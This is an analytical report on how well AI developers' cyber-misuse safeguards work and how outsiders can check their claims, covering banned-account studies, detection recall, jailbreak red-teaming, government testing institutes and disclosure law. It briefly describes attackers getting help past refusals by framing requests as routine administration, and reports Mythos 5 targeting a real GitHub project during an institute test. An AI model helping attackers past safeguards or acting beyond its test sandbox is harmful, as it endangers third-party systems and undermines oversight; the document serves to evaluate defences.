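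Anthropic pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 has probes that can disrupt this kind of misuse. The model came out in February 2026, when the campaign was nearly over, so the case is weak evidence about Anthropic's current protections.

OpenAI's part in the case is disputed. Gambit says that when Claude got stuck, the attacker asked ChatGPT how to move through the networks, which passwords he needed and how likely he was to be caught. OpenAI says it identified his attempts to break its rules and its tools refused. Both accounts could be true if the models refused openly malicious requests but answered ones that sounded like ordinary administration. The refusals would then have worked as designed, but the attacker would still have received useful help.

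### What 832 banned accounts add

Individual cases can't show trends, so Anthropic has also published an analysis of many accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had identified and the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

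Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% had it help write malware and 65% used it to disguise files or code, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. Four in five used Claude Code. The researchers gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of attackers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six.

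Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from those with enough detail to identify techniques, so they are not a random sample of attackers, or even of banned ones. The sample probably overrepresents attackers who lasted a while, because an account that Anthropic banned after its second message would have left little to study. It also excludes attackers who escaped notice. The low figure for movement inside networks could therefore mean that few attackers use Claude that way, or that such work looks too much like ordinary system administration for the monitors to catch.

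The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. To see how large that effect could be, suppose that each half of the year has 500 low-risk attackers and 500 higher-risk ones, and that the only change between the halves is how many higher-risk attackers the developer catches.

| Period | Low-risk attackers caught | Higher-risk attackers caught | Higher-risk share of those caught |
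|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 250 (50%) | 125 (25%) | 33% |
| Second half | 250 (50%) | 320 (64%) | 56% |

These invented detection rates reproduce the published rise almost exactly, even though the attackers in the example do not change. During the actual study, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers after discovering GTG-1002 in September 2025, around the start of the study's second half. The risk score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so an update could have changed how the researchers rated attackers as well as which ones they saw.

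Guru and colleagues argue that part of the rise is real, because attackers increasingly asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered. For example, requests to list a network's user accounts became more common, while requests to develop malware became less common. This is plausible, since the models became much better at such work during the year. But the evidence comes from the same detected accounts, so the shift could reflect a change in what Anthropic notices rather than in what attackers do.

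### The misuse nobody has counted

To calculate the recall of its monitoring, a developer would need to know how many attackers it missed. If Anthropic had missed 208 attackers while catching these 832, its recall would be 80%, but the same published data would also fit 7,488 missed attackers and a recall of 10%. The total number caught is also unknown, because Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says that the 832 are only a subset of the accounts the company banned.

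The number of published cases is a poor measure of how much misuse occurs or how well a developer detects it. A developer may report more cases because misuse has grown, because it has hired more investigators, or because it has become more willing to publish. A developer that reports nothing may have few attackers among its users or poor monitoring. Anthropic's detailed reports therefore don't show that criminals prefer Claude.

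Cases that outsiders find first are more informative, because they include attackers the developer missed. The Mexican breach is probably one such case. Anthropic also says it discovered a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. That operation involved propaganda rather than hacking, but it shows the same dependence on outside help.

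A developer could roughly estimate its recall from such cases by stating, for each one, whether it had banned the accounts before the outsider got in touch. If outsiders had found 20 attackers and the developer had already caught 12 of them, the estimate would be 60%. This would probably be too high, because attackers who are careless enough for outsiders to find, like the Mexican attacker who left his conversations exposed online, are also easier for the developer to catch.

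Security companies see many attacks that might belong in such a count. According to Amazon's researchers, cited in Claims Journal, a small group used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an AI agent did its own reconnaissance and moved through the network. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a Chinese spying group that used AI to improve its malware. However, signs of AI in an attack rarely reveal which account the attacker used, so these companies usually can't tell whether a developer had already noticed the misuse. Victims may also miss the attack. When Anthropic's own models broke into outside systems during tests, neither of the first two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed.

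### Why no case involved Fable or Mythos

Anthropic says that the cyber cases in its September 2026 report involved only Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. It adds that the safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. Fable 5 was available to the public, and people had been attacking its safeguards since its release, so Anthropic presumably means that it found no hacking operation that had used these models in earnest.

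Either strong safeguards or timing could explain this. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was subject to export controls, so it was available for only about 65 of those roughly 270 days. The hacktivist's campaign took place in the spring, and the Russian group had been using AI since February.

A rough calculation shows how little the absence proves. The report describes five hacking groups or individuals in detail. If such cases appear at random and at a steady rate, about 1.2 of the five would be expected in any 65 days (5 × 65 ÷ 270). The chance of seeing none in that time is:

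e⁻¹·² ≈ 30%

So even if Fable 5 had no safeguards and every attacker had switched to it on release day, there would have been about a 30% chance that none of the cases involved it. The real chance is higher, because attackers take time to change tools and investigators take time to find the attackers.

Restricted access is a good explanation for Mythos, which only approved organisations could use. The report includes some direct evidence that the restrictions held. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, stole API keys from an AI company and attacked about 30 others in four days. His stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

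Access restrictions explain much less about Fable, which anyone could sign up for. Anthropic's account checks do not keep out determined groups. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a campaign that used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of Opus models. Anthropic also mentions one copying campaign that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, so at least one group breaking the rules reached the newer models.

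Attackers may also have stayed with older models because those were good enough. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that included two university students, used older models to search network devices for flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. With results like that, the group had little reason to put up with Fable's frequent blocks. If this is why Fable is missing from the cases, its safeguards deterred attackers from using it, but they carried on with another Claude model.

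The fallback to Opus 4.8 could produce the same pattern. An attacker who began with Fable could do most of the harmful work with Opus, and an investigator who looked only at which model produced the answers would record the case as misuse of Opus.

Somebody may have misused Fable without Anthropic noticing. The 30-day retention rule should make such misuse easier to find, but a jailbreak that evades the classifiers may also evade the monitors that search for misuse afterwards.

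Timing and the usefulness of older models together seem enough to explain the absence of Fable cases, so it adds little to the red-teaming evidence that Fable's safeguards are strong. The comparison would be much more useful if Anthropic reported how many accounts attempted serious cyber misuse with Fable and with Opus over the same weeks, and how far each attempt got.

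## How outsiders check developers' claims

Most of the evidence about cyber safeguards comes from the companies that sell the models. They know far more about their safeguards than anyone else, but they profit from public trust. How much an outsider can rely on a result therefore depends on who chose the test, what access the testers had and who decided what to publish.

### Four kinds of check

Companies and journalists use words such as "verified" and "independently tested" for very different arrangements.

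| Check | Who chooses the scope | Access | Who publishes | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | The developer | Everything the company has | The developer | Only if the company's leaders decide to |
| Tester paid by the developer | Mainly the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the developer, sometimes the tester as well | No |
| Government institute, with the developer's consent | Both, by agreement | Whatever the developer provides, sometimes with safeguards off | Either | No |
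| Audit required by law | The law or a regulator | Whatever the law compels | Depends on the law | Only if the law gives a regulator that power |

Even a detailed system card leaves out part of what the company knew when it decided to release the model. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its Astra card as a public summary of an internal report. An internal advisory group based its recommendation on the full report, and OpenAI's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient for launch.

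Paid testers can get information that ordinary users can't. The four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards used a special API that showed them which stage had blocked a request. But a firm that wants more contracts from a developer has a reason not to embarrass it.

Outside testers are more useful to the public when they can publish their own findings. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the separate classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused the requests in one misuse test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, which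 would have left little time to fix any serious problem it found late.

When evaluators publish independently, other people can also use their findings to challenge a developer. The evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi used that estimate to dispute one of Anthropic's risk ratings. He also notes that the version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so an outside result may not apply exactly to the product people use.

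### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government set up in 2023, is a research directorate of the UK's science department. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI often gets access to models before launch. AISI depends on developers for that access.

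When the AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its own results, it is open about their weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the caveats in AISI's report on Zero Energy, the simulated network that both Astra models broke into. AISI had misconfigured a router, turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and used software patches from before September 2026. A developer reporting its own success would have less reason to list such flaws. But AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the test provides no evidence about whether they work.

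The public has mostly learned of AISI's findings on safeguards through developers' system cards, so the developer controls how much detail readers get. The Astra card includes a section on AISI's work, but it covers how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports there that AISI had limited time and could not finish testing the model as an agent. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. AISI wanted to use such summaries to monitor models during its cyber tests, so gaps in a developer's interface can make outside testing harder even when the developer cooperates.

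AISI's own problems have limited its testing too. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 targeted a real GitHub project during an AISI test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic had released Astra and Fable 5.1 a month earlier, during the pause.

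AISI warned that its compressed test of Fable 5 did not measure relative robustness. CNAS omits this warning when it reports, in consecutive sentences, that AISI broke GPT-5.5 within six hours and that it needed hours, then days, to make progress against Fable 5. Readers could easily take the two times as a ranking of the models' robustness.

CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the US Commerce Department, also tests models before release and relies on developers' cooperation. The public knows less about its findings on cyber safeguards than about AISI's. For example, its favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards reached the public through Anthropic.

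CAISI has no power to stop a release, but another part of the same department issued the order that took Fable 5 offline. That could make developers more willing to cooperate with CAISI, though also more cautious about showing it weaknesses they have not yet fixed.

### Checking that "no universal jailbreak was found"

To judge this claim, an outsider needs to know what the developer means by "universal", which version of the safeguards the testers attacked, and which tasks they tried. The outsider also needs to know how skilled the testers were, what access they had, how many hours they spent, what partial successes they had, and whether anyone repeated the attacks after the last fix.

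Anthropic publishes a fair amount of detail about how Fable 5.1's safeguards were tested. It reports how many hours Trajectory Labs spent and how many requests it made, and describes the 11 possible breaks that Anthropic decided not to count, so readers can disagree with that decision. It also reports that 10a Labs's testing used more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts, none of which produced anything an attacker could use as a weapon, but it doesn't say how long the work took. Readers can't inspect the transcripts. The card's section on attacks against the safeguards names no government tester, so all the evidence in that section comes from Anthropic and companies working with it.

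OpenAI reports that the four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met its criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. Both findings can be true, but the firms' result alone gives too favourable an impression. OpenAI does not say how many hours the firms spent testing.

OpenAI's criteria may leave out some serious jailbreaks. Testers first confirm that a technique gets the model to do more of what the policy forbids. For cyber jailbreaks, they then screen the technique on part of ExploitBench, which covers only V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A technique that helped with ransomware or moving through a network, but not with browser exploits, might therefore fail to qualify.

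Test results can also become outdated quickly as attack methods improve. CNAS says that in January 2026, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The next month, AISI published an automated method that CNAS calls the strongest yet for attacking closed models. The January result could have been accurate but still provided little evidence of how well the same defences would work in March.

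### Checking that "misuse was detected and stopped"

On its *Security* page, Anthropic says its investigators "identified and disrupted operations" in which people tried to use Claude maliciously. To check such a claim, an outsider would need to know when the misuse began, when the developer noticed it, when it closed the accounts, what the attackers had taken by then, and whether someone outside the company had reported the misuse.

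Some of this information is public for some cases, such as that of the hacktivist who used stolen keys for a month. Victims and security companies can confirm that an attack took place and what the attackers stole, as Microsoft did for the hotel Wi-Fi campaign. But only the developer's records can show when its systems first raised an alert. A developer could publish these dates without revealing how its detectors work, although attackers would learn roughly how long they might have.

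Even a complete timeline for every known case would not show how much misuse the developer missed. An auditor with access to its records could estimate this by examining a random sample of accounts that the developer had not flagged. Suppose that a developer has banned 700 attackers and has a million other accounts that do security work. The auditor examines 10,000 of those accounts and finds three attackers. The estimates would be:

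missed attackers ≈ 3 × (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) = 300

recall ≈ 700 ÷ (700 + 300) = 70%

With only three attackers in the sample, chance could easily distort the result. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 60 missed attackers (92% recall) to 880 (44% recall). The auditor could narrow this range by examining more accounts, especially those that resemble known attackers.

This method would provide much better evidence than a list of cases, but it would seriously intrude on privacy, because auditors would have to read the conversations of thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything. It also wouldn't cover customers whose data the developer doesn't keep.

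### What the system cards disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI published the cards for Fable 5.1 and Astra two days apart in September 2026, so the two make a good comparison.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of harmful requests | Refusals of fixed jailbreak prompts, with production classifiers off | Share of harmful examples that the classifiers flagged |
| Automated attacks | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search | Up to 400 calls per attempt, eight runs per model |
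| Outside attackers | Four private firms | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan |
| Failures | New jailbreaks that gave help with exploits | 11 possible breaks, none of which Anthropic counts |
| Effect on legitimate work | Share of defensive tasks completed, with and without verified access | How often the safeguards block defensive work, compared with other Claude models |
| Withheld material | The full internal safeguards report | Parts of a separate risk report |

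Anthropic gives more detail about individual attacks, while OpenAI gives clearer figures for how much legitimate work its safeguards block. Both tell readers that they withhold some information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions, which helps readers judge which conclusions might depend on the missing material.

OpenAI also corrects its cards after publication. In September, it revised Astra's results on a health test because it had misconfigured the original run. Outsiders would have struggled to find this mistake without repeating the test.

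OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that in early tests GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra had. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse, and acknowledges that they are now less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, welcomes the plain reporting but considers the problem only partly fixed. Such disclosures are more credible than most because they make the company's product look worse.

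Help Net Security reports that AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before release. These tests may not have covered the safeguards that Anthropic puts around the model, so they do not confirm the company's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before.

At least one outside result covers Google. FAR.AI found cheap universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Google has since announced a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. AISI has also agreed to expand its research collaboration with Google DeepMind. The agreement could lead to tests of Google's cyber safeguards, but it is not evidence of how well they work.

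### Why the figures can't rank developers

Similar attack success rates from two developers can measure different things. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could adapt and faced the full safeguards, completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5. OpenAI tested Astra using fixed jailbreak prompts with the production classifiers off, and 8.5% of the prompts succeeded. These results don't show which model would do better under the same test.

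The same problem affects capability scores, even when both companies use the same benchmark. OpenAI makes five attempts at each ExploitBench flaw and gives full credit if any of them ends with the model running its own code. The main figure from Anthropic is the average number of flags over all attempts. Consider a model that captures all 16 flags in one attempt at each flaw and eight flags in each of the other four. OpenAI's method would give it 100%. Its average would be:

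(16 + 4 × 8) ÷ 5 = 9.6 flags, or 60%

The companies also disagree about what their safeguards should block. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws at anyone's request, so its classifiers are working as intended when they let such a search through. A stricter developer could count the same exchange as a miss. The same classifier can therefore score perfectly under a loose policy and poorly under a strict one.

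Comparing one company's models over time is not much easier. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks on GPT-5.6 and about 200,000 on Astra. It may have tested Astra just as thoroughly, because the Astra figure covers only part of the work and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used, and OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient. The company also warns that safety scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable with scores from new ones.

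A fair ranking would require the same attackers to spend the same budget on the same tasks against each company's public product. FAR.AI and Scale AI have come closest, but FAR.AI used basic attacks and Scale AI tested single prompts. Neither result shows how the products would compare if experts had a week to attack them.

### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest legal powers over these models. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter lists large-scale cyberattacks among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Signatories must make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks and send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release. With some exceptions, they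 must also have independent evaluators test the model.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. Of these arrangements, the Commission's evaluations are the closest to a legally required audit, because the developer does not choose the scope and the Commission can act on the result. The outside evaluations under the Code are weaker because the developer normally picks the evaluator.

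California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also release a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, though the law does not require an outside audit. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

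California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only some cyber misuse. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Most of the misuse that Anthropic has reported would probably fall outside this definition, because people chose the targets and the known damage was smaller.

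Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both California's law and the EU's Code. Under it, Anthropic has outside evaluators test its models and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. So the rules may already have made outside testing more common, though Anthropic still selects the testers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The two state laws and the EU's Code don't specify what share of misuse cyber classifiers must catch or how long safeguards must withstand attack, so a developer can comply with all three even if experts can break its safeguards within hours.

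### Voluntary promises and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Outsiders could tell whether a company had kept its promise on cyber safeguards only if they knew who the auditor was, what it had examined and what it had found.

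Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could check things a visiting tester can't, such as whether staff respond to alerts and whether the published version of a test matches the internal one. A paper listed by GovAI, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argues that embedding evaluators allows deeper and more flexible assessment of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, or may have to sign agreements that prevent them from publishing bad news.

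It is unclear whether either company has carried out its pledge. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called for a law requiring embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes this as a proposal and mentions no evaluators already working inside Anthropic. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research suggests that METR has seen some internal information, but not that it has a permanent place inside the company.

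Amodei also wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test models before release, and regulators to have the power to block both releases and internal use. This would make outside testing, which is now mostly voluntary, a legal duty. It would also favour companies that can afford the process, including Anthropic, though the tests could still be useful.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Attackers could immediately use a published jailbreak or a list of the patterns that a classifier misses. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because some systems might still have been vulnerable. If developers published their exact thresholds for banning accounts, attackers would know how much they could do before anyone noticed.

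But secrecy also protects developers from criticism. Outsiders can't find mistakes in tests they can't see, and a company can overstate a modest result if nobody else has the data. Secrecy can hurt defenders too, as it did when Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002.

Much of the information outsiders need would help attackers very little. How many hours testers spent, what access they had, how many partial successes there were and the false positive rate do not reveal how to break a safeguard. Attackers might use these figures to choose the weakest product, but they can also find it by trying several. Developers therefore have a much stronger case for withholding methods than results.

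Producing a full version and a public version of each report would address many of the concerns on both sides. The EU's Code takes roughly this approach, with the AI Office receiving a full report and the public getting a summary where one is needed. California lets developers redact their published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe the nature of the redactions where possible, give reasons and keep the original for five years. These rules are useful only if someone with the power to see the full version has the time and skill to check it.

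Delayed publication would suit jailbreaks. A tester could give the developer a fixed period to fix the problem and then publish the outcome, leaving out the technique if it still worked on other models. Under the process CNAS proposes, CAISI and the National Security Agency would also authorise disclosure in a way that limits the danger. A government body that could also suspend a model might be too cautious about disclosure, so testers would need a right to publish at least a basic result without its approval.

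A common reporting format would make the public versions easier to compare. GovAI lists one for chemical and biological tests, STREAM (September 2025). A cyber equivalent could require every developer to state the tasks, the attackers' budget and access, the version of the safeguards, the successes before and after repairs, and the share of legitimate work blocked. If an outside tester checked the entries against the full records and confirmed them, the public could trust them much more without learning how to repeat the attacks.
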